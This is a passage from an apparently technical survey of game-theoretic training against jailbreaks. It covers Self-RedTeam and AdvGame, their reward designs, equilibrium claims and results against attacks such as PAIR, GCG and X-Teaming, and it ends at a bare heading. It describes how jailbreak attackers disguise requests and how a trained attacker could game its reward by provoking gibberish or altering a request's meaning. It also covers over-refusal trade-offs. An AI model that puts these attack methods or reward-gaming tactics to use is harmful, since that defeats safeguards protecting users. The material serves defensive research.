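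The zero-sum assumption also protects a developer that misjudges attackers. In the lethal-dose game, a developer that slightly underestimated how much attackers valued an answer got a payoff of −0.96 instead of 0.24. A developer that assumes pure hostility expects every attacker to try, even when trying doesn't benefit them. Its payoff is then $-4(1-r)$, so it sets the refusal rate $r$ to 1 and gets 0 however much attackers value an answer. But this also denies help to the nurses, and a zero-sum training scheme needs some way to keep the model from refusing everyone.

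### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues apply the zero-sum model to jailbreaks in a training method called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both attacker and defender, under different instructions. A round goes as follows:

1. The program draws a seed request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request to disguise it, and is supposed to keep its intent. A harmless request should end up looking suspicious.
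3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies.
4. A judge, the classifier WildGuard, labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the reply as harmful or harmless, and the reply as a refusal or not.

The attacker and the defender both reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Half of the seeds skip the attacker and go to the defender unchanged.

The main reward has two parts. Write $h$ for the stake on whether the reply is harmful and $f$ for the stake on whether the defender refused when it should have. The defender earns:

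| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | $-h+f$ |

The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything averages $h$, while a perfect one averages $h+f$. The second row is odd because a safe reply that steers a harmful request somewhere useful earns no more than needlessly refusing a harmless one.

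Two further rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles receive one for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format, and the attacker receives the other when the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed.

At each training step, the program freezes a copy of the model, generates a batch of rounds with it and computes the rewards. It then measures how much better or worse than usual each output did, using a separate scale for each role, and updates the shared weights. Liu and colleagues found the separate scales particularly important. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. The full method also mixes in ordinary supervised training on the model's own answers to harmless requests, to keep it from getting worse at conversation. Runs stopped after 200 steps and took roughly two to four hours on four GPUs.

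Sharing the weights saves memory, and Liu and colleagues also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots. However, safety training can also make the attacker refuse to write attacks. The attacker built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused in 1,144 of 4,527 samples (25%), while those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models refused at most 0.11% of the time. Paulus and colleagues object both to shared weights and to zero-sum rewards, under which an attacker can win just by provoking gibberish. Shared weights also make the game-theoretic interpretation less apt, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that each player could change its strategy alone, whereas here an update that improves the attacks may also change the defence.

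### Who leads in the formula

Liu and colleagues use the objective $\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$, where $V$ is the defender's average score when the attacker plays policy $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$. In a nested formula, the player who makes the inner choice knows the outer one. Read literally, this objective makes the attacker the leader, because the attacker fixes its policy first and the defender responds to it. A developer about to release a model faces the reverse problem, $\max_{\pi_D}\min_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$.

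Who moves first can matter. Suppose there are two ways to disguise a request and the defender can harden itself against only one. The defender scores 0 if it picks the disguise the attacker uses and −1 otherwise. If the attacker commits to one disguise first, the defender hardens against it and scores 0. If the defender commits first, the attacker uses the other disguise and the defender scores −1. If both can randomise, each does best to choose each disguise half the time, and the defender averages −1/2 whoever commits first.

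The order of moves makes no difference to the value of a finite zero-sum game in which both sides can use any mixed strategy. Paulus and colleagues argue that it also makes no difference if the defender can set the reply to each prompt separately. A trained network may not meet either condition. For example, there may be no single set of weights whose policy is an even mixture of two other networks' policies.

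Even when the value is the same, solving the problem with the attacker first can produce a bad defender. Against an attacker who mixes evenly, a defender that always hardens against the first disguise also averages −1/2, so it counts as a solution to the inner problem. But any attacker who notices this pattern will beat it every time. The theorem in the next part avoids this problem by assuming a Nash equilibrium. The question of order doesn't arise in the training loop, which has no inner and outer problem and updates both roles in the same step.

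### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a simplified score. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0. Liu and colleagues claim that in any Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ of this game, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. They prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose $\pi_D^*$ gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $q_0$.
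2. An attacker who always sent $q_0$ would hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so $V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*) \le -1$.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. They note that almost all of the defender's replies were harmless by the end of training. But a defender at the theorem's equilibrium would give no harmful answers on any test, and the largest model they trained still gave harmful answers to 37% of one set of disguised requests. It had learned to resist the attacker it trained against, which is much weaker than being safe against every prompt.

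Reaching an equilibrium wouldn't guarantee a useful model either. Suppose no reply to some harmful prompt scores better than a refusal. If the attacker sends only that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing, so a model that refuses every request satisfies the theorem.

The proof also treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas chatbots usually sample their replies. Suppose the attacker again sends only the prompt that is best refused, which holds the score to 0. On another prompt, $q_0$, the defender gives a safe answer worth 0.2 nine times in ten and a harmful one worth $-1$ one time in ten. The average score on $q_0$ is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.08$, so an attacker who minimises the average score won't switch to it. The defender gains nothing by fixing its reply to a prompt that nobody sends. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the defender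 is sometimes unsafe, and a real attacker would send $q_0$ until it got a harmful answer. The subgame perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use rules this out, because it requires the defender to reply optimally even to prompts that nobody sends.

Another difficulty is that the game used in training includes rewards that the theorem leaves out. Liu and colleagues argue that these can be read as limits on the policies each side may choose. Both sides must keep to the format, attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts, and defenders must not refuse harmless requests. Within those limits the payoffs are still opposite, so they argue that the theorem applies unchanged. They add that the rewards used in training approximate the limits more closely as their weight increases.

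The third step fails as written because the equilibrium defender can't switch to refusing everything, which would break the ban on refusing harmless requests. The second step has a similar problem, because an attacker who always sends $q_0$ never writes a harmless prompt.

Both steps work for a harmful $q_0$ if the attacker sends it only when given a harmful seed that $q_0$ faithfully disguises. If doing so could hold the score on that seed to −1, the equilibrium attacker must already be holding it there, so every prompt it writes for that seed draws an unsafe reply. The defender could then score higher by refusing only those prompts, without breaking the ban. This restores the contradiction, provided that a prompt's text determines whether it is harmful. That is true by definition under the judge's labels, but a nurse and a poisoner who send the same words then get the same label.

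The reward table also resolves the problem, because in training a needless refusal only lowers the defender's reward. It still earns $h-f$, while a harmful answer earns at most $f-h$. If $h$ is larger than $f$, refusing everything beats giving harmful answers, and the original third step works again. The theorem therefore fits a mild penalty for over-refusal better than an outright ban.

### What the training achieved

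Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model with its refusals removed. The table gives test results from before and after training. The tests use disguised requests from WildJailbreak, both harmful and harmless, and ready-made attacks from HarmBench.

| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
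|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The Qwen models kept or slightly improved their scores on a test of general helpfulness, while both Llama models lost about three points. The safety gains don't seem to come only from overfitting to the judge. When a different classifier judged the 7B model's training and WildGuard judged the tests, most safety scores improved slightly further.

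Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without an adapting attacker to find out whether the attacker helps. When both methods included supervised training, self-play had the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak for all five models. For example, the rate for Qwen 14B was 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with defender-only training, and for Llama it was 21.4% and 25.9%. On HarmBench, however, the two methods were within two points for the four ordinary models. On a third collection of jailbreaks, gathered from public use, they were within one point, and the defender-only models did slightly better.

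The advantage may be largest on WildJailbreak because it also supplied the training seeds. All the seeds were plain requests, and only the runs with an attacker disguised any of them. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of an adaptive attacker from the benefit of training on disguised requests at all, or on more examples. A defender trained on a fixed set of disguised requests would have been a better control.

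Self-play had a wider lead on Qwen 14B without supervised training. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 27.2%, compared with 51.4% for the defender trained alone, and it also did better on the other two collections. But its win rate on the helpfulness test dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised training restored the helpfulness but made the model somewhat less safe.

The attacker trained alone against a fixed defender kept succeeding but became repetitive. When GPT-4o sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, 86% fell under a single tactic, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. It also drifted from its instructions, and only about 60% of its rewritten prompts kept the intent of the seed. Repeating one tactic may well be a best response to a fixed defender, but it would make this attacker a poor training partner, because a defender could learn to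 block that tactic and little else.

The effect on over-refusal depends on the test. All five models answered fewer of the disguised harmless requests after training, but four of the five answered slightly more of the plain questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Self-play without private reasoning cut the share of disguised harmless requests that the ordinary Llama model answered from 98.4% to 52.8%. With private reasoning the share was 85.2%, and supervised training raised that to 93.6%. Fewer attacks succeeded on Llama after latent adversarial training, a rival method that perturbs a model's internal activations, than after Self-RedTeam, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous.

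All the attack success rates so far come from fixed lists of prompts. Liu and colleagues also ran three attack methods that adapt to the target model, though only on the Qwen models. PAIR rewrites a prompt after each failure, AutoDAN generates new prompts from the most successful ones, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
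| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play helped in every case, and it roughly halved PAIR's success on two of the three models. But X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time. The X-Teaming tests used only 50 harmful requests, so the improvement on the 7B model amounts to about four fewer successful attacks. In Self-RedTeam the attacker sends only one prompt per round, so the defender never trains against a request spread over several turns.

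## The case that attacker and defender do not have opposite aims

A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a phishing email and gets a page of nonsense has wasted a query. The developer also loses, because a model that produces nonsense is useless to ordinary customers. A zero-sum game cannot represent this outcome, because one side must gain whatever the other loses.

The payoffs $u_D = B - H$ and $u_A = G - C$ are opposite only if the help to ordinary users plus the attacker's gain ($B + G$) exactly equals the harm plus the search cost ($H + C$), and nothing about chatbots makes that likely. The fraudster's gain depends on getting an answer he can use, and it may be far smaller than the harm to his victims.

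### Two models, each with its own reward

Paulus and colleagues built a training method called AdvGame around the idea that the two sides' aims differ. It trains an attacker $\rho$ and a defender $\pi$ as language models that share no weights. In their view, a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions cannot also be a safe defender.

Each round starts from a seed request $s$ of class $c$, harmful or harmless. The attacker sees both and writes a disguised prompt $x$. The defender sees only $x$ and writes a reply $y$. The two models pursue coupled objectives:

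$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\rho(x\mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c,s)}\right]$$

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Both averages run over the same rounds, so each model's result depends on what the other does. The second term in each line penalises the model, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model, usually its starting version. This penalty keeps the attacker's text readable, so the defender is not trained against the unreadable strings that some attack programs produce.

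The rewards $R$ are implicit. A judge model looks at two replies side by side and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than giving each reply a score in isolation. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these choices to rewards:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1, for example, means that the judge prefers the better reply 73% of the time.

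For a harmless seed, the judge ranks the defender's more compliant reply higher. For a harmful seed, it ranks the better *deflection* higher, where a deflection is a safe reply that engages with the subject but leaves out the dangerous part. The judge's instructions score a plain refusal 3 to 5 out of 10 and a constructive redirection 8 to 10. Self-RedTeam's reward instead ranks the refusal above the redirection.

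An attacker could cheat by changing what the seed prompt means. For instance, it could turn a harmless chemistry question into a real request for bomb-making instructions and collect its reward when the defender deflects. The judge prevents this by first checking whether each rewritten prompt keeps the seed's meaning and always preferring a faithful prompt to an unfaithful one.

A training step then goes as follows:

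1. The attacker writes two versions of the seed, and the judge checks both for faithfulness.
2. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better reply.
3. If both prompts are faithful, the judge decides which was the better attack by comparing the winning reply to each. The attacker therefore practises against a slightly better defender than the current one.
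4. The program updates both models at once, making each winning text more probable relative to the losing one.

For a winning reply $y_w$ and a losing reply $y_l$, the defender's update reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

and the attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies. The prompts and replies come from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves.

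### Why not just negate the defender's reward?

The simplest attacker reward would be $R_{\text{att}} = -R_{\text{def}}$. Paulus and colleagues reject it because it makes the attacker's task too easy. Suppose a judge gives every reply to a harmful request two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it deflects the request and one for how well it answers it. The defender's reward is the deflection score. The numbers below are illustrative.

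| Reply to a harmful request | Score as a deflection | Score as an answer | Attacker's reward, negated | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Safe redirection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the negated reward, the attacker scores as much for provoking gibberish as for a successful jailbreak. The real judge's instructions put direct answers and unreadable text in the same band, 0 to 2. If gibberish is easier to provoke, the attacker will learn to provoke it, and the defender will get little practice against jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues expect such training to end far from an equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

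AdvGame instead swaps the criteria. The attacker earns the answer score on harmful seeds and the deflection score on harmless ones. It can gain only by getting the defender to treat one class of request as the other, and gibberish earns it nothing.

Swapping the two scores would be equivalent to a zero-sum game if they always added up to 10, because the attacker's reward would then be the defender's reward negated plus 10, and adding a constant changes nobody's best choice. The two designs differ only because some replies, such as gibberish and curt refusals, score poorly on both scales. The swap captures the attacker's need for a usable answer but leaves out the effort an attack takes. It also doesn't describe real attackers on harmless requests, since few people who write jailbreaks care whether a chatbot refuses those. That half of the reward is there to prevent over-refusal.

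The gibberish argument applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, because Liu and colleagues score harm and refusal separately, with stakes $h$ and $f$. If their classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker gets $f-h$ for provoking it with a harmful prompt. That is more than the $-h-f$ it gets for a refusal, but $2h$ less than it gets for a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, gibberish gives the defender the maximum reward, so the attacker has no reason to provoke it, and only the penalty for drifting and the supervised training discourage the defender from producing it.

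### The claimed equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues state that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They assume that each model can choose its output probabilities separately for every input, with no limit imposed by the network, and that $\beta$ is positive. The penalty then gives each side's problem a single peak. For the defender it lies at

$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

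where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker's solution has the same form, using its average reward against $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 80% of the time and deflects it the other 20%, and the reward for deflecting is higher by 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in training, the equilibrium defender deflects with probability $0.2e^{10}/(0.2e^{10}+0.8)$, or about 99.98%. At $\beta = 1$ it deflects only about 40% of the time. Every reply the reference model might give keeps some probability, so this equilibrium doesn't guarantee a safe reply every time.

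The penalty also makes the attacker keep some probability on every faithful prompt that its own reference model might write, so the defender has to reply well to all of those prompts. This rules out equilibria, possible in Liu and colleagues' game, in which the defender is unsafe on a prompt that the attacker never sends.

But the argument for a unique equilibrium fails for the trained defender. This defender is not given the seed or its class, so its best reply to an ambiguous prompt depends on the attacker's strategy.

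The formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't contain $R_{\text{att}}$, so with unrestricted policies, negating and swapping would lead to the same defender. The choice between them matters because real networks are imperfect and improve mainly on the prompts they are trained on.

AdvGame is still a simultaneous-move game, because neither side commits first. Whether the payoffs are opposite and whether one side leads are separate modelling choices. Wen and colleagues also train separate attacker and defender models, but they keep the safety payoffs opposite and solve the game in the order of the messages. Brückner and Scheffer's spam filter model has both a leader and payoffs that are not opposite. A Stackelberg version of AdvGame would choose the defender by predicting how an attacker would retrain against it, whereas AdvGame's actual update takes the current attacker's prompts as given. AdvGame also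 doesn't model deterrence, because the attacker faces no penalty for attacking and has no option to refrain.

### Safety, usefulness and adaptive attacks

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama attacker started from a copy of the model with its refusals removed. The table compares the original models with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. All figures are percentages. The first six rows give attack success rates, where lower is better, and higher is better in the last three rows.

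| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN, jailbreaks from public use | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
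| TAP, adaptive | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG, adaptive | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous, answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard, general usefulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame does best against PAIR and the similar program TAP, which both write readable prompts. It has no clear advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, which uses the model's weights to construct unreadable strings. All three attack programs ran with default settings, so they were much weaker than the tuned attacks of Nasr and colleagues. Both AdvGame models did better than the original models on Arena-Hard, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

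The Llama results are weaker. Public jailbreaks still succeeded 42% of the time, and the model answered only about 70% of the disguised harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to produce a wide range of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Latent adversarial training, applied to the slightly older Llama 3, performed almost the same on disguised requests, with 5.8% of attacks succeeding and 68.0% of harmless requests answered. It also stopped every DAN attack, but it answered only 62.0% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous and scored 20.7% on Arena-Hard.

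The comparison with Self-RedTeam is fairer for Qwen than for Llama, because Paulus and colleagues used the published Qwen weights but trained the Llama version from the public code. Their Llama copy over-refuses much more than the original. It answered 72.8% of the disguised harmless requests, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for the original. The teams' judges differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. AdvGame also had a much larger judge and far more computing power than Self-RedTeam, with up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs against two to four hours on four GPUs.

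### Does the reward design explain the gains?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, separate weights, judge and training algorithm. Paulus and colleagues removed or replaced several parts of AdvGame on Qwen to see which matter. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker trained only to keep to the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
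| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| Numerical scores and Self-RedTeam's type of algorithm | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the payoffs, because every version of AdvGame swaps the rewards. The version with numerical scores comes closest. It beats Self-RedTeam on all three collections, and PAIR succeeds against it 15.0% of the time instead of 37.2%. But it also gives the attacker its own weights, and either change could account for the improvement. On Llama, the same version lets through 1.5% of the disguised harmful requests but answers only 45.6% of the harmless ones.

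The moving average and the side-by-side judge clearly matter a lot. Without the moving average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even with the swapped rewards. Training the attacker only for format, with no jailbreaking reward, raised attack success by 0.4 points on HarmBench and 8.1 points on WildJailbreak. A negated reward could still do more damage than no reward if it taught the attacker to look for gibberish. Rerunning AdvGame with the defender's preferences inverted for the attacker and everything else unchanged would test this.

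### A game between helpfulness and harmlessness

Conflicting aims also arise within the defender, since a developer wants replies to be both helpful and harmless. *AGD* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adversarial Game Defense, a method in which the two players are small networks attached to the protected model. One adjusts the model's internal signals to make replies more helpful, and the other adjusts them to make replies more harmless. Each network first computes its own best adjustment, and the program then blends the two and repeats until neither network can improve its result alone. The payoffs are not opposite, so an adjustment can raise both. The method also corrects unusual values in the model's attention weights and uses a second, safety-trained model to guide the choice of each word.

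On Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, four kinds of attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time without the defence and never with it. However, Pan and colleagues used an existing set of 200 attack prompts and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the top harm rating of 5. Most of the protection also came from the safety-trained model's guidance. Without it, the attacks on Vicuna succeeded 60% to 98% of the time, whereas replacing the game with a single adjustment raised the rate to 2% at most. The game may contribute more to helpfulness. On Llama 2, the full method scored 5.34 on a conversation test, compared with 4.99 for the guidance alone and 5.70 for the undefended model. The attacker is not a player in this game, so it provides no evidence about what attackers want.

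### The zero-sum reply

Defenders of the zero-sum model can answer that a developer doesn't need to know what attackers want. Let $u_D(\pi,\rho)$ be the defender's payoff and define the worst case as

$$v(\pi) = \min_{\rho}\, u_D(\pi,\rho)$$

A defender that plays $\pi$ gets at least $v(\pi)$ against any attacker, whatever the attacker's aim. The attacker's payoff is not used in the formula for $v(\pi)$ or in the safety proof of Wen and colleagues. In that proof, a defender that sometimes gave an unsafe reply with a negative reward could do better by giving a safe fallback instead, so it wasn't replying optimally.

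The swapped reward is based on a guess that attackers want usable answers to harmful requests. Someone who wants to embarrass a company by making its chatbot produce nonsense has the aim that the negated reward describes, and AdvGame does not train the defender against this kind of attacker.

Planning for the worst case can make a model much less useful, as in the lethal-dose game, where it led the developer to refuse everyone. The guarantee also depends on finding the worst case. The minimum in $v(\pi)$ is taken over every possible attacker, but training explores only the attacks that one attacker model learns to try. If gibberish earns the same reward as a jailbreak, training does little to push that model towards finding more jailbreaks.

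A developer can fix this and keep the game zero-sum by penalising the defender more for harmful instructions than for nonsense. Few developers think a page of nonsense is as bad as working instructions for a weapon. If the defender loses 1 for the nonsense and 10 for the instructions, an attacker with the opposite payoffs will prefer the instructions whenever it can get them more than a tenth as often as the nonsense. The gibberish problem therefore arises partly because the judge gives the defender the same lowest score for both failures.

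## When the two models choose the same defender

A developer often can't tell whether attackers will study its AI model before they act. This uncertainty does no harm if the Stackelberg and simultaneous-move models lead to the same choice of defender. They do in zero-sum games where both sides can randomise freely, and in a class of general-sum games that researchers built for airport patrols.

### The minimax theorem

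Let $V(x,y)$ be the defender's average payoff in a zero-sum game when the defender plays $x$ and the attacker plays $y$. For any such game,

$$\max_x \min_y V(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x V(x,y)$$

On the left the defender commits first, and on the right the attacker does. The defender can't lose by moving second, because for any particular $x$ and $y$

$$\min_{y'} V(x,y') \;\le\; V(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{x'} V(x',y)$$

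The left end depends only on $x$ and the right end only on $y$, so the inequality still holds when the defender picks the best $x$ and the attacker picks the best $y$.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the two sides are equal if the game is finite and both players can use any mixed strategy. The defender then has a strategy that secures the same average payoff whether or not the attacker sees it first.

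A later theorem by Maurice Sion covers games with infinitely many strategies. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) sets out its conditions. Each player's strategy set must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. The payoff must be concave in the maximising player's strategy and convex in the other player's. Concavity means that an average of two defender strategies earns at least the average of their payoffs. Mixed strategies in a finite game meet these conditions because the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

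### Two loopholes

The earlier game with two disguises, in which the defender can harden itself against only one, violates the first condition if the players can't randomise, because the defender's two choices are then separate points with no options between them.

| | Defender commits first | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side may randomise | Attacker always wins | Attacker never wins |
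| Both sides may randomise | Attacker wins half the time | Attacker wins half the time |

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for classifiers. Half the inputs belong to class A and are at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B and are split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One assigns only the far left of the line to class B, and the other assigns only the far right.

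Under attack, either classifier alone gets every input wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker must push each class A input left or right, either push works against only one classifier, and the error rate falls to 3/4. If the attacker instead commits to pushing right, the defender can use the classifier that gets class A inputs wrong only when they are pushed left, and the error rate is 1/2. The attacker succeeds on every class B input in all these cases, so the order of moves affects only class A, where the attacker's success rates are the same as in the table.

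*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) had already proved that a game of this type has no Nash equilibrium if the classifier and the attacker are both deterministic. Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap between the two orders of play disappears once both can randomise, if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. The attacker then has an optimal strategy, while the defender can get arbitrarily close to the optimum but may not reach it.

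In the example, however, the coin toss is the best defence only because the defender has just two classifiers. A deterministic classifier that assigns every input to class A would beat the coin toss, because it is wrong on exactly half of the inputs and no attack can raise that error rate. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, when there are two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust, although the developer may not be able to build it.

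They also give an exact formula for what mixing achieves within a limited set. For each input, take the share of the mixture's classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time, and subtract the largest share it can fool with a single change to the input. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Then

$$\text{error of the mixture} = \text{average error of its members} - \text{average gap}$$

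In the example, the gap is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for class A. It is 0 for class B, because moving an input to 0 fools both classifiers. The average gap is therefore $\tfrac14$, and the mixture's error is $1 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$.

A developer that switches at random between two safety-trained models would likewise gain only to the extent that different prompts break them, because a prompt that breaks both always gets through. Even where the gap is large, these results measure the attacker's average success, and a jailbreaker may need to succeed only once. If each try has a 50% chance of working and the developer chooses a model at random again for each message, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is 99.9%. Most of the theory also covers only two classes, which fits a choice between answering and refusing but not the full range of replies. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization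 in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) begins to extend it to more classes using graph theory.

### A separate reply to every prompt

Now suppose that the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, and that reply $r$ to prompt $q$ is worth $v(q,r)$ to it. If the attacker sends each prompt with probability $\pi_A(q)$, the defender's payoff is

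$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D) = \sum_q \pi_A(q) \sum_r \pi_D(r\mid q)\, v(q,r)$$

The defender controls only the inner sums, and each prompt has its own. Whatever the attacker's probabilities are, the defender can't do better than to give each prompt a reply $r^*(q)$ that maximises $v(q,r)$. Call this policy $\pi^*$. It is a best response to every attacker, so

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D) = \min_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A,\pi^*) \le \max_{\pi_D}\min_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

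The last step holds because $\pi^*$ is one of the policies to which the defender could commit. The general inequality runs the other way, so the two orders have the same value, namely

$$\min_q \max_r v(q,r)$$

The attacker sends the prompt whose best reply is worth least. The argument doesn't need convexity or randomness. In the game with two disguises, a defender that can choose its reply to each prompt separately would harden itself against both. Paulus and colleagues rely on the same separation between prompts when they claim that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium.

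The argument fails if the value of a reply depends on who sent the prompt, as with the nurse and the poisoner. In a zero-sum game, the conclusion can still follow from the minimax theorem, because a defender that can set any probability for any reply has a convex set of policies.

When prompts share weights, there may be no setting of the weights that produces $\pi^*$. The developer then has to accept a worse response to one prompt to get a better response to another, and the best balance depends on how often attackers send each. Suppose, as in the two-loophole game, that one setting scores 0 on the first disguise and −1 on the second, and another does the reverse. If a third setting scores −0.3 on both, the developer should use it, because it guarantees −0.3 while a coin toss between the first two averages −0.5. The developer then no longer gains from randomising. How much the order of moves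 matters therefore depends on how good a compromise the weights allow.

Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. It covers only a sample of prompts, and the model's replies to the rest depend on how it generalises. Training against two attackers that send different prompts can therefore produce two different defenders, even if the same policy would have been best against both.

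Neural networks don't meet Sion's conditions if their weights are the strategies, since averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Gidel and colleagues point out that many games have a well-behaved payoff when the strategies are instead the functions the networks compute. There may still be no network of the same size that computes the average of two others, but they show that a network with $Kp$ weights can reproduce the average of $K$ networks with $p$ weights each.

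From this and a similar result for mixtures of distributions, they derive an approximate minimax theorem for a single pair of networks. But the theorem guarantees each network's performance only against much smaller opponents, whose size grows roughly with the permitted error times the square root of $p$. With 8 billion weights and a permitted error of 0.1, that comes to about 2,000 weights, ignoring a constant factor. The theorem also applies to simple networks, not language models. It offers a reason training one attacker and one defender might work, but it doesn't justify ignoring the order of moves.

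### When a worse reply is the better commitment

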